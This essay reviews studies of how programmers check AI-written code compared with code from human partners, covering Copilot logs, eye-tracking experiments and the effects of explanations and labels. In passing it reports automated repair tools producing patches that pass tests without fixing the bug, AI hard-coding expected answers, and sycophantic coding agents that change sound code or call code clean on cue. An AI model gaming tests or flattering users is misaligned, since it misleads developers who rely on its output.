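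None of the 12 features the network used describes the text of the suggestion. Eleven are recent averages and totals for the developer or the project, and the twelfth is the editor version. Developers who press Tab out of habit, regardless of the code, would be predictable from these features, but past acceptance rates also reflect the work developers do. Someone writing routine code that the tool handles well could read every suggestion, accept most of them, and be just as predictable as someone who accepts without reading. A few developers who leave the tool on but never use it would also be very easy to predict.

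The role of the editor version is similarly unclear. Removing it reduced the network's accuracy more than removing any other feature, and removing the developer's acceptance rate had the second-largest effect. The company told the researchers that the version of the AI model changes along with the editor, and suggested that the model, trained on older data, had become less useful as the editor and its code libraries changed. But newer versions also came later in the six months, so they would also have had lower acceptance rates if developers had simply lost enthusiasm for the tool.

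This kind of log doesn't show whether a developer read a rejected suggestion or never looked at it. Jiang and colleagues say that rejection forces developers to pause, review the code and discard it. But if developers at this company behaved like those in the eye-tracking study, and looked at every suggestion they accepted, then they didn't read about 50 of every 90 suggestions they rejected. Unread suggestions may also help explain why acceptance rates vary so much. Jiang and colleagues cite a study in which Copilot users rejected about 70% of the suggestions shown to them, a much lower rate than in their own study. A tool that counts every suggestion that flashes up during typing will have a lower acceptance rate than one that counts only those that stay on the screen, even if developers judge the code in the same way.

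The log also omits much of the checking that developers do after accepting a suggestion. It records changes to accepted code only if the developer makes them before the tool generates its next suggestion, which may be seconds later. If a developer accepts three suggestions in a row and then corrects the first, the log contains the three acceptances but not the correction.

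## Do programmers look at code less closely with an AI than with a human partner?

Programmers probably look at code a little less closely with an AI than with a human partner, but the evidence is thin. In Al Madi's 2022 experiment, students spent 12% to 16% less time looking at each token of code when they worked with Copilot than when they worked with another person. This experiment is the source of the claim that AI-written code gets less visual attention, but its published averages mix Copilot's code with code the students typed themselves.

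### The Minesweeper experiment

Al Madi recruited 21 computer science students, ranging from beginners in their first course to people who had completed several internships. Each student worked on a text version of Minesweeper in Python for 20 minutes with Copilot, 10 minutes as the driver in a human pair and 10 minutes as the navigator. None had programmed the game before, and they played several rounds first to learn the rules. The three conditions came in random order, so practice should not have favoured any one condition.

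The eye tracker took 1,000 samples a second while a chin rest kept the student in range. Al Madi dropped recordings that were corrupt or off by more than 1.5 degrees, which was a problem with some students who wore glasses. The gaze results therefore come from 15 students. His software drew an area of interest around every token and matched fixations to tokens. The table shows his averages per token and the percentage gaps calculated from them.

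| Measure per token | Copilot | Driver | Navigator | Copilot against driver | Copilot against navigator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of fixations | 2.10 | 2.38 | 2.33 | 12% lower | 10% lower |
| Total fixation time | 585 ms | 696 ms | 664 ms | 16% lower | 12% lower |
| First fixation | 273 ms | 284 ms | 279 ms | 4% lower | 2% lower |
| Single fixation | 282 ms | 292 ms | 281 ms | 3% lower | about equal |

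A single fixation is a look at a token that the student looked at only once. On the other three measures, Copilot differed from both human conditions with a p-value below .001, meaning that if the test's assumptions hold, chance alone would produce gaps this large in fewer than one experiment in a thousand. For single fixations, the p-value was .032, which is above the paper's threshold of .01 but below the more common threshold of .05.

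Programmers spent less total time looking at code with Copilot mainly because they looked fewer times. Their average fixation (total time divided by number of fixations) lasted 279 milliseconds with Copilot, only 2% to 5% shorter than the 285 as navigator and 292 as driver. This is somewhat worrying because, when Smith and colleagues had programmers search for memory bugs, those who succeeded came back to the faulty line or stayed on it longer.

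The difference is small in absolute terms, and on average the students were still reading the code when they worked with Copilot. If the comparison on line 8 of the shop function counts as four tokens, students would, at these averages, look at it for 2.3 seconds over the whole trial with Copilot, 2.8 seconds as driver and 2.7 seconds as navigator.

### More code in the same time

After adjusting for trial length, Al Madi found that students produced an average of 19 logical lines of code (roughly, complete statements) with Copilot, compared with 11 as driver and 15 as navigator with a human partner. This difference also missed the paper's threshold for significance (p = .03), but the extra code could still explain the whole gap in attention.

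Time per token is the total time spent looking at code divided by the number of tokens, so it falls when the amount of code grows faster than the time spent looking. If a line contained about the same number of tokens in each condition and the students had looked at code for the same total time, going from 11 lines as drivers to 19 with Copilot would have cut their time per token from 696 milliseconds to about 403. Going from 15 lines as navigators to 19 would have cut it from 664 to about 524. The actual Copilot figure was 585, so under the same assumption about tokens per line, the students looked at code for about 45% longer in total with Copilot than as drivers, and about 12% longer than as navigators. These are rough estimates, partly because the line counts cover all 21 students and the gaze data only 15.

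So the students may have done more reading with Copilot while giving each part of the code less time. If so, the likely cause of the gap is that they had more code to get through, rather than that they trusted the tool too much. The gap can still do harm, because the fault in the shop function is in a single token, and extra time spent on the other nine lines won't expose it unless that time includes rereading the rule.

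The type of code also affects the average. Routine code, such as the brackets and commas in a list of board squares, needs very little reading. If Copilot fills in a lot of it, the average falls even if the student reads every difficult line as carefully as before. A fairer comparison would match tokens from the Copilot trial with similar tokens from the human trials.

### Which tokens the averages cover

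Students typed part of the code themselves during the Copilot trial, but the results table has only one column for that trial, which combines Copilot's code with the students' own. Al Madi did not publish separate averages for the two, though the recordings may allow them, since a figure in the paper shows suggested code in grey with an area of interest around each token.

The overall average of 585 milliseconds doesn't show whether students looked longer at Copilot's tokens or their own. If Copilot wrote half the tokens and students looked at their own for 696 milliseconds, as they did when driving, then Copilot's tokens must have averaged 474 milliseconds. That gap of 32% would be twice the published one. But the overall average would be the same if the two figures were swapped. This isn't far-fetched, since a student who has just typed a line already knows what it does, while a suggestion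 is new to them.

The paper also doesn't explain how it treats tokens that a student never looked at. A student might accept a block of 50 tokens after looking at half of them for 600 milliseconds each and never looking at the rest. The average is 300 milliseconds if the unseen tokens count as zeros, but 600 if the analysis leaves them out, the same as for a student who looked at all 50 for that long. If the analysis did leave them out, the experiment would have understated the behaviour that Al Madi was worried about. The share of accepted tokens that students never looked at would be more useful than any number in the table.

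### How many independent observations

Al Madi compared the conditions with a one-way analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than variation within the groups would explain. The test assumes independent observations. The paper doesn't give the number of observations, but the results suggest that Al Madi treated each token, rather than each student, as an observation.

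The evidence for this is the first-fixation duration, which was 273 milliseconds when students worked with Copilot and 279 when they acted as navigator. If the test had used one average per student in each condition, it would have compared 45 numbers. A gap of 6 milliseconds could then reach a p-value below .001 only if the students' averages were almost identical, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 4 milliseconds. People differ far more than that. In *An Eye for Trust*, where 37 students reviewed patches (proposed fixes) to a Java program, the average fixation on high-priority patches lasted about 648 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of about 212.

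Tokens from the same student are not independent, because someone who rushes through the Copilot trial will probably rush through most of its tokens. Treating them as independent usually makes p-values too small. Pooling tokens across students can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose two students read at the same speed with or without Copilot: one always spends 400 milliseconds on a token, and the other always spends 700. As drivers they write 100 tokens each, and the average over all 200 is 550 milliseconds. With Copilot, the quick reader accepts large blocks and ends up with 400 tokens, while the slow reader still has 100. The average over all 500 is 460 milliseconds, or 16% lower.

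These numbers are invented, and most of Al Madi's students may have looked at each token for less time with Copilot. Comparing each student's Copilot average with the same student's average in a human pair would help show whether they did. Al Madi made the data public, so other researchers can run that analysis without a new experiment.

### Typing, watching and reading

Drivers look at code partly to type it. At five keystrokes a second, the name `subtotal` takes 1.6 seconds to type, and the driver may look at it for some of that time, whereas Copilot produces the whole name at once. Drivers' longer viewing times therefore include some looking that has little to do with checking. Navigators don't type, so they are a better comparison, and their viewing times are closer to those of Copilot users.

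But navigators also have reasons to look at the code besides checking it, such as following what the driver is writing. Researchers who study human pairs sometimes track both people's eyes at once to measure how closely their attention matches. *Cognitive Alignment Drives Attention* (2026) cites work by Pietinen and colleagues in which matching gaze was associated with effective problem-solving. *Can providing feedback on gaze and mental-effort synchrony improve pair programming performance?* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Villamor and Rodrigo that compared the gaze of successful and unsuccessful pairs. This kind of correlation doesn't show that shared attention makes pairs successful, because two people who both understand a program will tend to look at the same parts of it. Still, the navigator may spend some of the 664 milliseconds keeping up with the driver. Partners also talk, which can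 add checks that an eye tracker doesn't record.

The experiment had no condition in which students worked alone without AI, so it can't show whether Copilot reduces attention or a human partner increases it. Students might naturally watch the screen more closely when another person is sitting next to them, even if only because they don't want to look idle.

*Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) compares coding with and without AI, but doesn't include a human partner. It predicts longer fixations without AI, because developers must build the solution themselves while repeatedly consulting diagrams of the program's design. It doesn't predict which condition will have more fixations, because exploring widely may raise the count, while heavy mental load can lower it by narrowing attention to a few places. If this reasoning is right, the slightly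 shorter fixations in Al Madi's Copilot trials may reflect less writing, not less checking, and the lower number of fixations could have several causes.

### What Al Madi concluded

In the abstract, Al Madi states the result too strongly when he writes that programmers "direct less visual attention to model generated code." He is more careful in the discussion, where he describes fewer fixations and less reading time during the Copilot trial and suggests that this might be a sign of less inspection or of automation bias. He also reports seeing some students accept suggestions with little or no inspection, and says some suggestions were so long that students had to scroll to see all of them. These observations support his concern about reduced inspection more directly than the averages do, but he doesn't say how many students accepted suggestions this way or how often.

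Al Madi tested one possible explanation, that Copilot's code was easier to read. Five programmers rated 20 snippets without knowing where they came from, on a scale from 0 (very unreadable) to 4 (very readable). Snippets from the Copilot and navigator trials both averaged 2.1 and those from the driver trials 2.4, a difference that was not significant. Copilot trials scored 3 on Halstead difficulty, a formula based on counts of operators and operands, compared with 1 for driver trials and 2 for navigator trials. Only the difference from driver trials was significant, and it may not mean much, because the score tends to rise with the amount of code and the Copilot trials were twice as long. Neither measure suggests that the students spent less time on Copilot's code because it was easier.

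Al Madi left open whether the lower attention did any harm, and the experiment did not measure how many faults the students missed. He wrote that further studies were needed to verify the results, and he planned a larger one that would include professional developers.

Less time looking at code doesn't necessarily mean a worse check, because people also look longer when they are confused. *Ivie* (2024), which presents a tool that adds explanations to newly generated code, acknowledges this weakness in its own measure, the total time people spent looking at that code. Al Madi's totals have the same weakness.

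*An Eye for Trust* reports a gap in looking time of about the same size and also measures accuracy. The students fixated on material for an average of 236 seconds per patch labeled low-priority, 13% less than the 271 seconds per patch labeled high-priority. They judged 63% of the low-priority patches and 70% of the high-priority ones correctly, a difference that was not statistically significant. The experiment shows that a gap of this size can occur without a clear drop in accuracy, but it was too small to rule out a real effect on accuracy, and these figures are for total time per review, not time per token.

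### Newer comparisons

Among the newer papers, *AI or Ally?* (Salib and Sharafi, 2026) comes closest to Al Madi's question. It uses eye tracking to study how students rely on Copilot and on human peers, though reliance is related to attention rather than the same thing. The paper can't yet count for or against Al Madi's finding because its entry in the Polytechnique Montréal repository has no abstract or results.

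Two passages in *An Eye for Trust* compare working with Copilot to working with a peer, but they don't fit the rest of the paper and probably describe a different experiment. In the paper's own experiment, students reviewed six patches with different priority and author labels. One passage, in the methods, instead describes each participant fixing two bugs with help from either a peer or Copilot. The other, a figure caption, describes greater visual effort on outputs and errors with Copilot, and more attention to the panel that shows the project's structure. *AI or Ally?* shares an author, Sharafi, with *An Eye for Trust*, but that is not enough to attribute the caption's result to it.

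The caption includes no numbers or statistical test, so it is weak evidence at most. If it is accurate, programmers with Copilot may do more of their checking by watching the program run. Al Madi's measure would miss this because it counts only fixations on code.

In another recent experiment, Welter, Schneider and colleagues compared human pairs with individuals using Copilot, but they analysed how knowledge passes between partners. Gardella, Prather and colleagues (2026) used a set-up close to Al Madi's in *Fast and Forgettable*. Their 22 students wrote Python for 20 minutes with a human teammate and for 20 minutes alone with Copilot. The researchers measured performance, learning, workload and emotion, but not gaze.

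Gardella's students performed significantly better with Copilot, which makes it more plausible that people with an AI tool get through more code in the same time and so have less time for each part. But Gardella and colleagues also cite a study of 39 students by Lyu and colleagues, in which human pairs scored higher on assignments than individuals with AI, and one of 234 students by Fan and colleagues, in which the two did about equally well. If the amount of code differs less in some settings, the gap in attention per token may be smaller there too.

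A week later, Gardella's students attempted the tasks again on their own, which gives a rough idea of how much they had taken in. Their scores fell more on the tasks they had first done with Copilot, but those scores had started higher, and at the retest they were not significantly lower than the scores on the tasks done with a human. Students who had barely read Copilot's code would probably have done clearly worse. However, these students knew their bonus depended on balancing performance with understanding, so they had more reason to read the code than Al Madi's students, who got a $10 gift card regardless.

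Other eye-tracking studies look at AI help in more detail but don't compare it with a human partner. Alakmeh and colleagues tracked gaze on individual suggestions, which Al Madi's published averages don't separate. *Beyond the Prompt* describes an experiment in which novices summarised code, and AI help changed where they looked, how often, and how deeply they engaged with elements such as loops and method calls. An average over all tokens can hide such changes. If variable names far outnumber comparisons, a student who spends less time on the names and more on the comparisons would have a lower average, but would be more likely to notice the `>` on line 8.

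## What does talking with a human partner add to the checking?

A human partner can ask why a line is there, and the person who wrote it has to give a reason. That explanation can reveal a fault that both people missed when reading the code. In experiments, people with a human partner explained themselves more than people working alone with an AI tool, and they accepted a smaller share of what they were told on trust. But the researchers mostly recorded what people said and which code they kept, not how many faults they missed.

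### How a question exposes a fault

Suppose the driver types the comparison on line 8 of the shop function, and the navigator asks why it uses "greater than". The navigator can ask this without suspecting a fault. The driver answers that orders over 50 ship free. The navigator remembers the rule as "50 or more", so they check line 2, which confirms this, and the driver corrects the sign. If the navigator had misremembered, the line would stay as it was and the navigator would have learned the correct rule.

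In *Two Elements of Pair Programming Skill*, Zieris and Prechelt (2021) analysed recordings of professional pair programmers and found that good pairs maintain a shared mental model of the task and the program, and deal with differences in understanding when they notice them. The recordings also show that a developer can agree to a proposal without being able to judge it. In one session, a developer asked several questions about a design over two minutes, got no useful answers, and then agreed to his partner's proposal with "Yeah, sure." His agreement, like a log entry for pressing Tab to accept generated code, is weak evidence that he had checked what he was accepting.

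A developer who reads finished code alone can ask the same question about line 8 but must also answer it. The line shows what the program does but doesn't show how its author understood the rule. If the developer also remembers the rule as "over 50", there is no partner to disagree.

Ma, Wu and Koedinger (2023), in *Is AI the better programming partner?*, report that human pairs spend about a third of their time mainly on communication, which forces them to explain their thinking. They also cite a study in which pairs who criticised each other's ideas more were more successful at debugging, though this is only a correlation. Copilot users spend a similar share of their time on comparable work, about 22% thinking about and verifying suggestions and 12% writing prompts. Ma and colleagues suggest that this work may bring some of the benefits of explaining things to oneself, but without a second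 person to verify the answer.

### The Saarland experiment

Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Transfer in AI Pair Programming*, recorded this kind of talk with human partners and with Copilot. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students at Saarland University to work either in pairs without AI (six pairs) or alone with Copilot (seven students). Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in eight missing functions, most of which read or change a database, in a password manager of about 400 lines. The Copilot users thought aloud so that both groups produced speech to analyse.

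The researchers divided the transcripts into episodes. An episode starts when someone shows that they need to know something, or offers knowledge, and it can end in five ways. The person may show that they understand the answer, for instance by restating it in their own words, or may accept it on trust without fully understanding it. They may also give up, get sidetracked, or decide the question doesn't matter.

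The pairs had 210 episodes, an average of 35 per session, and the Copilot users had 126, an average of 18. The last two columns of the table show the published shares multiplied by these averages.

| How the episode ended | Copilot, share | Human pair, share | Copilot, per session | Human pair, per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understood | 58% | 62% | 10.4 | 21.7 |
| Accepted on trust | 28% | 12% | 5.0 | 4.2 |
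| Gave up | 11% | 10% | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Got sidetracked | 2% | 13% | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| Judged unnecessary | 1% | 3% | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The differences in trust and in getting sidetracked were statistically significant, and the other three were not. Welter and colleagues conclude that programmers accept Copilot's suggestions with less scrutiny than a human partner's.

The per-session figures suggest a slightly different account, in which the human partner may have added understanding more than removed blind trust. Copilot users accepted something on trust about five times per session, and pairs did so about four times. But pairs had about 11 more episodes per session that ended in understanding. Many of the pairs' episodes were short questions that one partner could answer at once. Copilot users had no easy way to ask such questions, because the version in the experiment offered suggestions but had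 no chat.

Accepting a suggestion on trust is not the same as over-reliance. In an example from Welter and colleagues' paper, a student wonders whether a database change needs a "commit", the instruction that saves it. He says he doesn't know and would just like to try it, adding, "If GitHub Copilot says so, it'll be right." Trying it is a kind of check. The suggestion was probably right too, since the paper reports that most Copilot users forgot these instructions until the tool suggested one. Some then realised that their other functions needed the same line. The experiment did not measure how often the code that students trusted was wrong.

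The method probably exaggerates the difference in talk. Someone thinking aloud without a human partner has little reason to say "I get it", so some understanding would go unrecorded. One person labelled all the episodes and four others checked a random sample, but anyone reading a transcript could tell the condition from the number of speakers. The researchers also treated episodes from only 13 sessions as independent in their statistical tests, as Al Madi apparently did with tokens.

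Saarland University (2025) said in its press release on the results that developers also learn less from AI-generated code. The experiment didn't test learning, and the paper only argues that frequent trust could lead to shallower learning.

### Other comparisons of human and AI partners

Earlier work compared the code people produced rather than how they talked with a partner. In a 2022 experiment, Imai had people program Minesweeper, the game Al Madi also used, with either Copilot or a human partner. The Copilot users added and deleted more lines. Imai interpreted the additions as higher productivity and the deletions as lower quality. Ma and colleagues question whether added lines measure productivity, because pressing Tab adds lines whether or not they are useful. Deleted lines are also a doubtful measure of quality, since a developer who deletes a bad suggestion has checked it.

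Ma and colleagues found mixed results for both human and AI partners, and no study that compared human pairs, people with AI and people working alone. Fan and colleagues have since made that comparison in the study of 234 students from the previous section. According to Welter and colleagues' summary, students with AI outperformed those working alone, while human pairs felt the strongest sense of collaboration. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* summarises two more studies with a similar pattern. Takai and colleagues (2023) found that AI help improved speed and readability, while human pairing strengthened knowledge sharing. Chen and Liang (2024) found that students got quick answers from ChatGPT but had trouble understanding its code.

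These studies replace the human partner with an AI, so they change two things at once. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* (Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues, 2026) kept the AI in every condition and varied only the human partner. Ten pairs of students who already knew each other took part. Each student worked for 17 minutes alone with an AI assistant, 17 with their partner and one shared assistant, and 17 with their partner and an assistant each. The assistant could comment without being prompted and was set to give hints before solutions.

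Students working alone with the assistant never gave a reason for a proposal. Among students working in pairs, reasons made up 5.3% of what they said when they shared an assistant and 2.6% when each had their own. One student said that her partner caught mistakes she "didn't even think twice about". The students working alone may also have had reasons, but nothing made them say them.

Students also used less AI code in their solutions when they had a partner. An estimated 23% of the lines came from the AI when students worked alone, compared with a little over 1% in both partner conditions. The 23% estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4% to 67%. Students completed about as many subtasks in all three conditions, though ten pairs would be too few to detect a small drop.

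Daryanto and colleagues attribute the change partly to being watched. Students' sense of responsibility for understanding suggestions scored 6.1 out of 7 when the pair shared an assistant, compared with 2.8 when they worked alone. Pairs with separate assistants scored only 2.6, yet they used as little AI code as pairs who shared one. Working things out with a partner may therefore matter more than being watched.

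Students working alone used 83% of the assistant's suggestions, compared with 67% for pairs sharing an assistant and 45% for pairs with separate ones. These aren't acceptance rates, because the researchers counted a suggestion as used even if students only discussed it or asked a follow-up question. One pair still took 56% of their final code from the AI. They barely spoke to each other, and one of them attributed this to habit.

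### When human partners check badly

People defer to each other as well as to machines. In *Managing Power Gaps as an Element of Pair Programming Skill*, Ververs, Berger and Prechelt (2025) studied 21 recorded sessions from five German software companies and interviewed developers at four others. They describe a "power gap", in which one partner feels less able to take part. It usually begins with a difference in knowledge and grows when the more knowledgeable partner lectures or takes over, and the other partner may then withdraw.

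In one session, talking kept two developers from using knowledge they already had. They had to choose how a test should compare a result with the expected one, and one of them explained the options at length. The other, tired of being lectured, stopped listening and cut him off, then scrolled through the editor's suggestions and chose a comparison that the researchers judged less suitable.

The less senior partner sometimes knows more. In another session, a developer in his first week took the lead, and the colleague who was meant to introduce him to the company declined to take the keyboard back because he had reached the limits of his own knowledge. At that point, the colleague was in a poor position to check the newcomer's code.

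Pairs also drift off topic. In the session with the newcomer, Zieris and Prechelt counted twelve abrupt changes of subject, which stretched a 30-second explanation to about ten minutes. The Saarland pairs were often sidetracked too. The examples from both German studies of professionals show how talk fails but not how often, because the researchers were looking for problems.

A second programmer also costs a second salary. Ma and colleagues cite an experiment in which pairs finished 29% sooner than individuals. At that rate, a task that takes one person 10 hours would take a pair 7.1 hours, or 14.2 paid hours, 42% more than one person working alone. In another study they cite, pairs produced fewer defects per line in complex code but not in simple code. On that evidence, a partner might be worth the money for complex code, such as a large shop's billing rules, but probably not for a ten-line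 function.

### Asking the assistant for its reasons

Developers can now ask the tool what a navigator would ask. Copilot has a chat and an "/explain" command (*Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, 2025), so the Saarland experiment is out of date on this point. The evidence so far gives little reason to think that an explanation alone makes people better at finding faults, and in one experiment incomplete explanations raised participants' confidence.

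In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) tested explanations on 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true of a function's result and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer saw ten functions with AI-written assertions, some correct and some incorrect, and most came with a plain-English explanation. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident about both.

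Explanations did not significantly improve people's accuracy, even when they matched the assertion exactly. People took about 115 seconds per answer with an exact explanation and 94 with none, so they seem to have read it without gaining much. They did worst with incomplete explanations. For the shop function, an incomplete explanation would be "large orders ship free", which is true but doesn't give the limit. With these, people judged 54% of assertions correctly, compared with 63% with no explanation, but rated their confidence at 4.25 out of 5 instead of 3.99, a statistically significant rise. The researchers describe the drop in accuracy relative to no explanation as anecdotal, but accuracy was significantly lower than with exact explanations.

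The explanations in this experiment were fixed comments, so people could not ask questions about them. In a chat, a developer who read "large orders ship free" could ask how large. Being able to ask might make a conversation more useful than a comment, but only for people who notice what is missing.

In an experiment with 34 participants, *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) found that the fullest explanations produced the most trust in an AI reviewer. Yet participants who got them rejected its recommendations more often than those who got moderate explanations. The extra detail may have given them more to disagree with, which would be a good sign only if they were right to disagree.

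Explanations that point to particular lines may help more, because the reader can check them. In *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (2026), code-linked explanations of possible security flaws seem to have helped people find and understand a flaw without raising their trust in the tool's verdict. Developers who tried *Rasoi* (2026), a tool that draws the structural changes an agent has made, similarly said they understood their code better but did not trust the agent more. One valued a check that didn't rely on the agent's own explanation. These findings are mostly people's impressions, and *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), which tested AI-rewritten error messages, warns that explanations may feel clearer without helping people repair code.

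The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports a trial in which 52 mostly junior developers used an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant scored significantly worse on a knowledge test than those without, though according to the headline, asking why avoided the harm to learning. But the trial didn't randomly assign who asked why, only who had access to the assistant, so the developers who asked may simply have been more eager to understand.

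A developer who challenges an AI tool also learns less from its reaction than from a colleague's. If a human driver still defends a line after two objections, that is some evidence that the line is right. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that coding agents keep changing sound code when users repeatedly ask for improvements, so an agent that gives way has not necessarily found a fault. An agent's agreement can be just as uninformative. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) warns that a model may be more likely to call code clean if the question suggests that it is. Asking what the function charges for a basket worth exactly 50 is therefore better than asking "Line 8 looks right, doesn't it?", because the developer can run the function and compare the answer with the rule.

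## Does knowing that an AI wrote the code change how it is read?

Reviewers who believe a machine wrote the code look at different parts of the change and probably look for longer. It is much less certain that they catch more faults.

In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review*, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) asked ten students to accept or reject six patches to jFreeChart, a large Java project for drawing charts. They attributed three of each student's patches, picked at random, to jGenProg, a program that repairs code automatically, and the other three to an invented programmer, "David Gilbert".

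The students spent almost the same time on a patch whether it was labelled as machine-written (348 seconds) or human-written (350 seconds). They accepted 60% of the machine-labelled patches and 52% of the human-labelled ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But they looked more at the code containing the bug when the patch was labelled as human-written, and more at the unit tests, which each check one small piece of the program, when it was labelled as machine-written.

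Looking at the tests is a sensible way to review an automated repair. Bertram and colleagues note that repair programs often produce patches that pass the available tests without solving the problem. If such a program had only the first section's tests of the shop function, which use baskets worth 20, 80 and nothing, it could settle on `subtotal > 50`. A reviewer who reads those tests might notice that none uses a basket worth exactly 50, but would learn very little from only confirming that they pass.

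Bertram and colleagues report that the name changed the distribution of attention, with F(1,5) = 2.149 and a p-value below .05, but those numbers give a p-value of about .20. The degrees of freedom may be misprinted. *An Eye for Trust*, which shares an author and a method with this paper, also reports F(1,5) throughout, and its p-values fit if the first number should be 5 and the second much larger. With the same correction, Bertram's p-value would be about .06. A separate test of how long students looked at the code containing the bug did reach significance, but the study had only ten students, so the shift towards tests is worth following up but not established.

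The students rated patches labelled as human-written more readable and better in style, but they rated patches labelled as machine-written higher overall and were more comfortable giving a critical task to the machine.

### Repairing Copilot's code, with and without being told

Tang and colleagues asked 28 people, mostly students, to find and repair 12 bugs in three small Java programs that Copilot had partly or wholly written. They told only half of the participants where the code came from. In one task, Copilot had written the expected answers directly into the program, and in another it had incorrectly given a lion feathers. The sample logs in the paper date from September and November 2022, so its findings about the quality of AI code are out of date.

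Of the 14 people who weren't told that an AI wrote the code, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised it, even though they had all just had a tutorial on Copilot and could use it during the tasks. The interviewer's question revealed that an AI had written the code, so some of the other three may have overstated what they had realised. For most people in this experiment, the code's origin could affect how they read it only if somebody told them.

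Participants who were told that an AI wrote the code fixed an average of about 6.9 of the 12 bugs, compared with 5.4 for those who were not told. The informed group did better on eight bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. The table shows the main differences, averaged per task.

| Measure | Told | Not told | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of bugs fixed | 57.7% | 44.6% | .042 |
| Total fixation time | 254 s | 207 s | .050 |
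| Time reading the task instructions | 49 s | 67 s | .029 |
| Searches and jumps to related code | 4.6 | 2.8 | .078 |
| Time in saccades | 2.3 s | 1.7 s | .076 |
| Uses of Copilot | 11.2 | 6.1 | .093 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | .042 |

Tang and colleagues interpret the extra searching and saccade time as greater search effort, and the longer fixation time and higher effort ratings as a heavier workload. People who knew that Copilot wrote the code looked at it about 23% longer, followed it through more of the program, found the work harder, and fixed more of the code.

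However, many of the p-values are weak. The researchers compared the groups on roughly two dozen measures and treated any p-value below .10 as partial evidence. Chance alone would put two or three measures below .10, and they report ten. Ten is more than chance would usually produce if the measures were independent, but they overlap. If the group that was told happened to include a few more diligent people, it would have looked longer, searched more and fixed more bugs even without being told.

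At least one of the tests also seems to treat linked observations as independent, as Al Madi apparently did. Tang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.103 between a gaze measure and success, with a p-value of .066. A correlation that small would need about 320 observations to produce that p-value. The experiment had 28 people and 336 pairings of a person and a bug, so the test probably counted each pairing as a separate observation. If the researchers also counted pairings when they compared the bugs fixed, the p-value of .042 for that comparison is too low as well.

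### Switching between the code and the prompt

In both of Tang's groups, participants often looked back and forth between the code and the surrounding comments, most of which were the prompts that had produced the code. One participant described checking the output against the input given to Copilot. *An Empirical Study of Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing AI-Generated Code*, an earlier and smaller study of nine people by Tang, Chen and colleagues, also found that programmers reviewed the prompt and the code after accepting a suggestion.

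Tang and colleagues present switching between code and comments as particular to AI-written code. Their experiment can't establish that, because it included no code written by people. A programmer would have good reason to compare a colleague's function with the comment above it, too.

The paper concludes that people who were told an AI wrote the code spent relatively more time on prompts, but its figures contradict this. It reports the ratio of time on code to time on comments as 0.233 for people who were told and 0.179 for the others. That would mean everyone spent at least four times as long on comments as on code, and the people who were told spent relatively less time on comments. The ratio is probably upside down. If so, the people who were told spent 23 seconds on comments for every 100 on code, compared with 18 in the other group, which fits the conclusion. With a p-value of .093,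 the result is weak evidence either way.

There is stronger evidence that people who were told an AI wrote the code spent less time on the task instructions. They probably missed little in this study, because the comments mostly repeated the instructions. But spending less time on the instructions is risky when the prompt leaves out part of the requirement. If the shop's written policy said "50 or more" and the prompt said only "free delivery on large orders", a reviewer who compared the code with the prompt would find that they agreed, even if the code used the wrong cutoff.

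### Human-written code with an AI label

Everyone in Tang's experiment read code containing mistakes typical of AI. Khojah and colleagues avoided this by using only human-written code and falsely labelling some of it as AI-generated. Their 32 participants were practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years in the industry.

Each participant reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers adapted the files from two popular open-source projects, using versions from before October 2021 to be sure that no AI tool had contributed. They added faults and poor style, and chose seven areas, each two to about 25 lines long, that could be labelled as AI-generated. They told participants that they worked for a company that allowed developers to use an internal chatbot, CodeForgeAI, if they labelled its code. The chatbot was fictional,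 so no participant had used it before.

The label was a prominent banner in the code that showed the chatbot's name, the time of generation and the prompt. The editor highlighted both the banner and the code below it.

Every participant saw two files with labels and two without, and each file had labels for 16 participants and none for the other 16. This crossover design helps to separate the effect of the label from differences between readers. Suppose two areas are equally difficult, and one reviewer normally needs 30 seconds for each while another needs 20. The slower reviewer sees a label on the first area, and the faster one sees a label on the second. If the label makes everybody 40% slower, the slower reviewer takes 42 seconds on the first area and 30 on the second, while the faster one takes 20 and 28. Comparing each reviewer's times with and without the label gives the correct 40%,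 but a researcher who looked only at the first area would wrongly conclude that the label had doubled the time.

In a crossover study, participants tire, and someone who has seen one AI label may become suspicious of the next file even if it has no label. Khojah and colleagues therefore used eight orders, with four participants in each, and included order effects in their analysis.

### What the Bayesian model estimated

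The researchers modelled each participant's total fixation time on each area. In simplified form, the model is:

```text
log(expected time) = baseline + reader + area + label
                     + (label × area) + order effects
```

The "reader" term accounts for some people reading more slowly than others, and the "area" term accounts for difficult code taking longer to read. The "label × area" term, an interaction, allows the label to matter more for some areas than for others. A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for each term and narrows it using the data. This produces a distribution for each effect, and the researchers call an effect credible if the middle 95% of its distribution excludes zero.

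For the label, that distribution had an average of 0.33 and a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.56. Because the model uses logarithms, an effect of 0.33 multiplies the time by e^0.33, or about 1.4, and the interval corresponds to factors from about 1.1 to 1.75. The label probably made people look longer, but the size of the effect is uncertain. There were no credible order effects.

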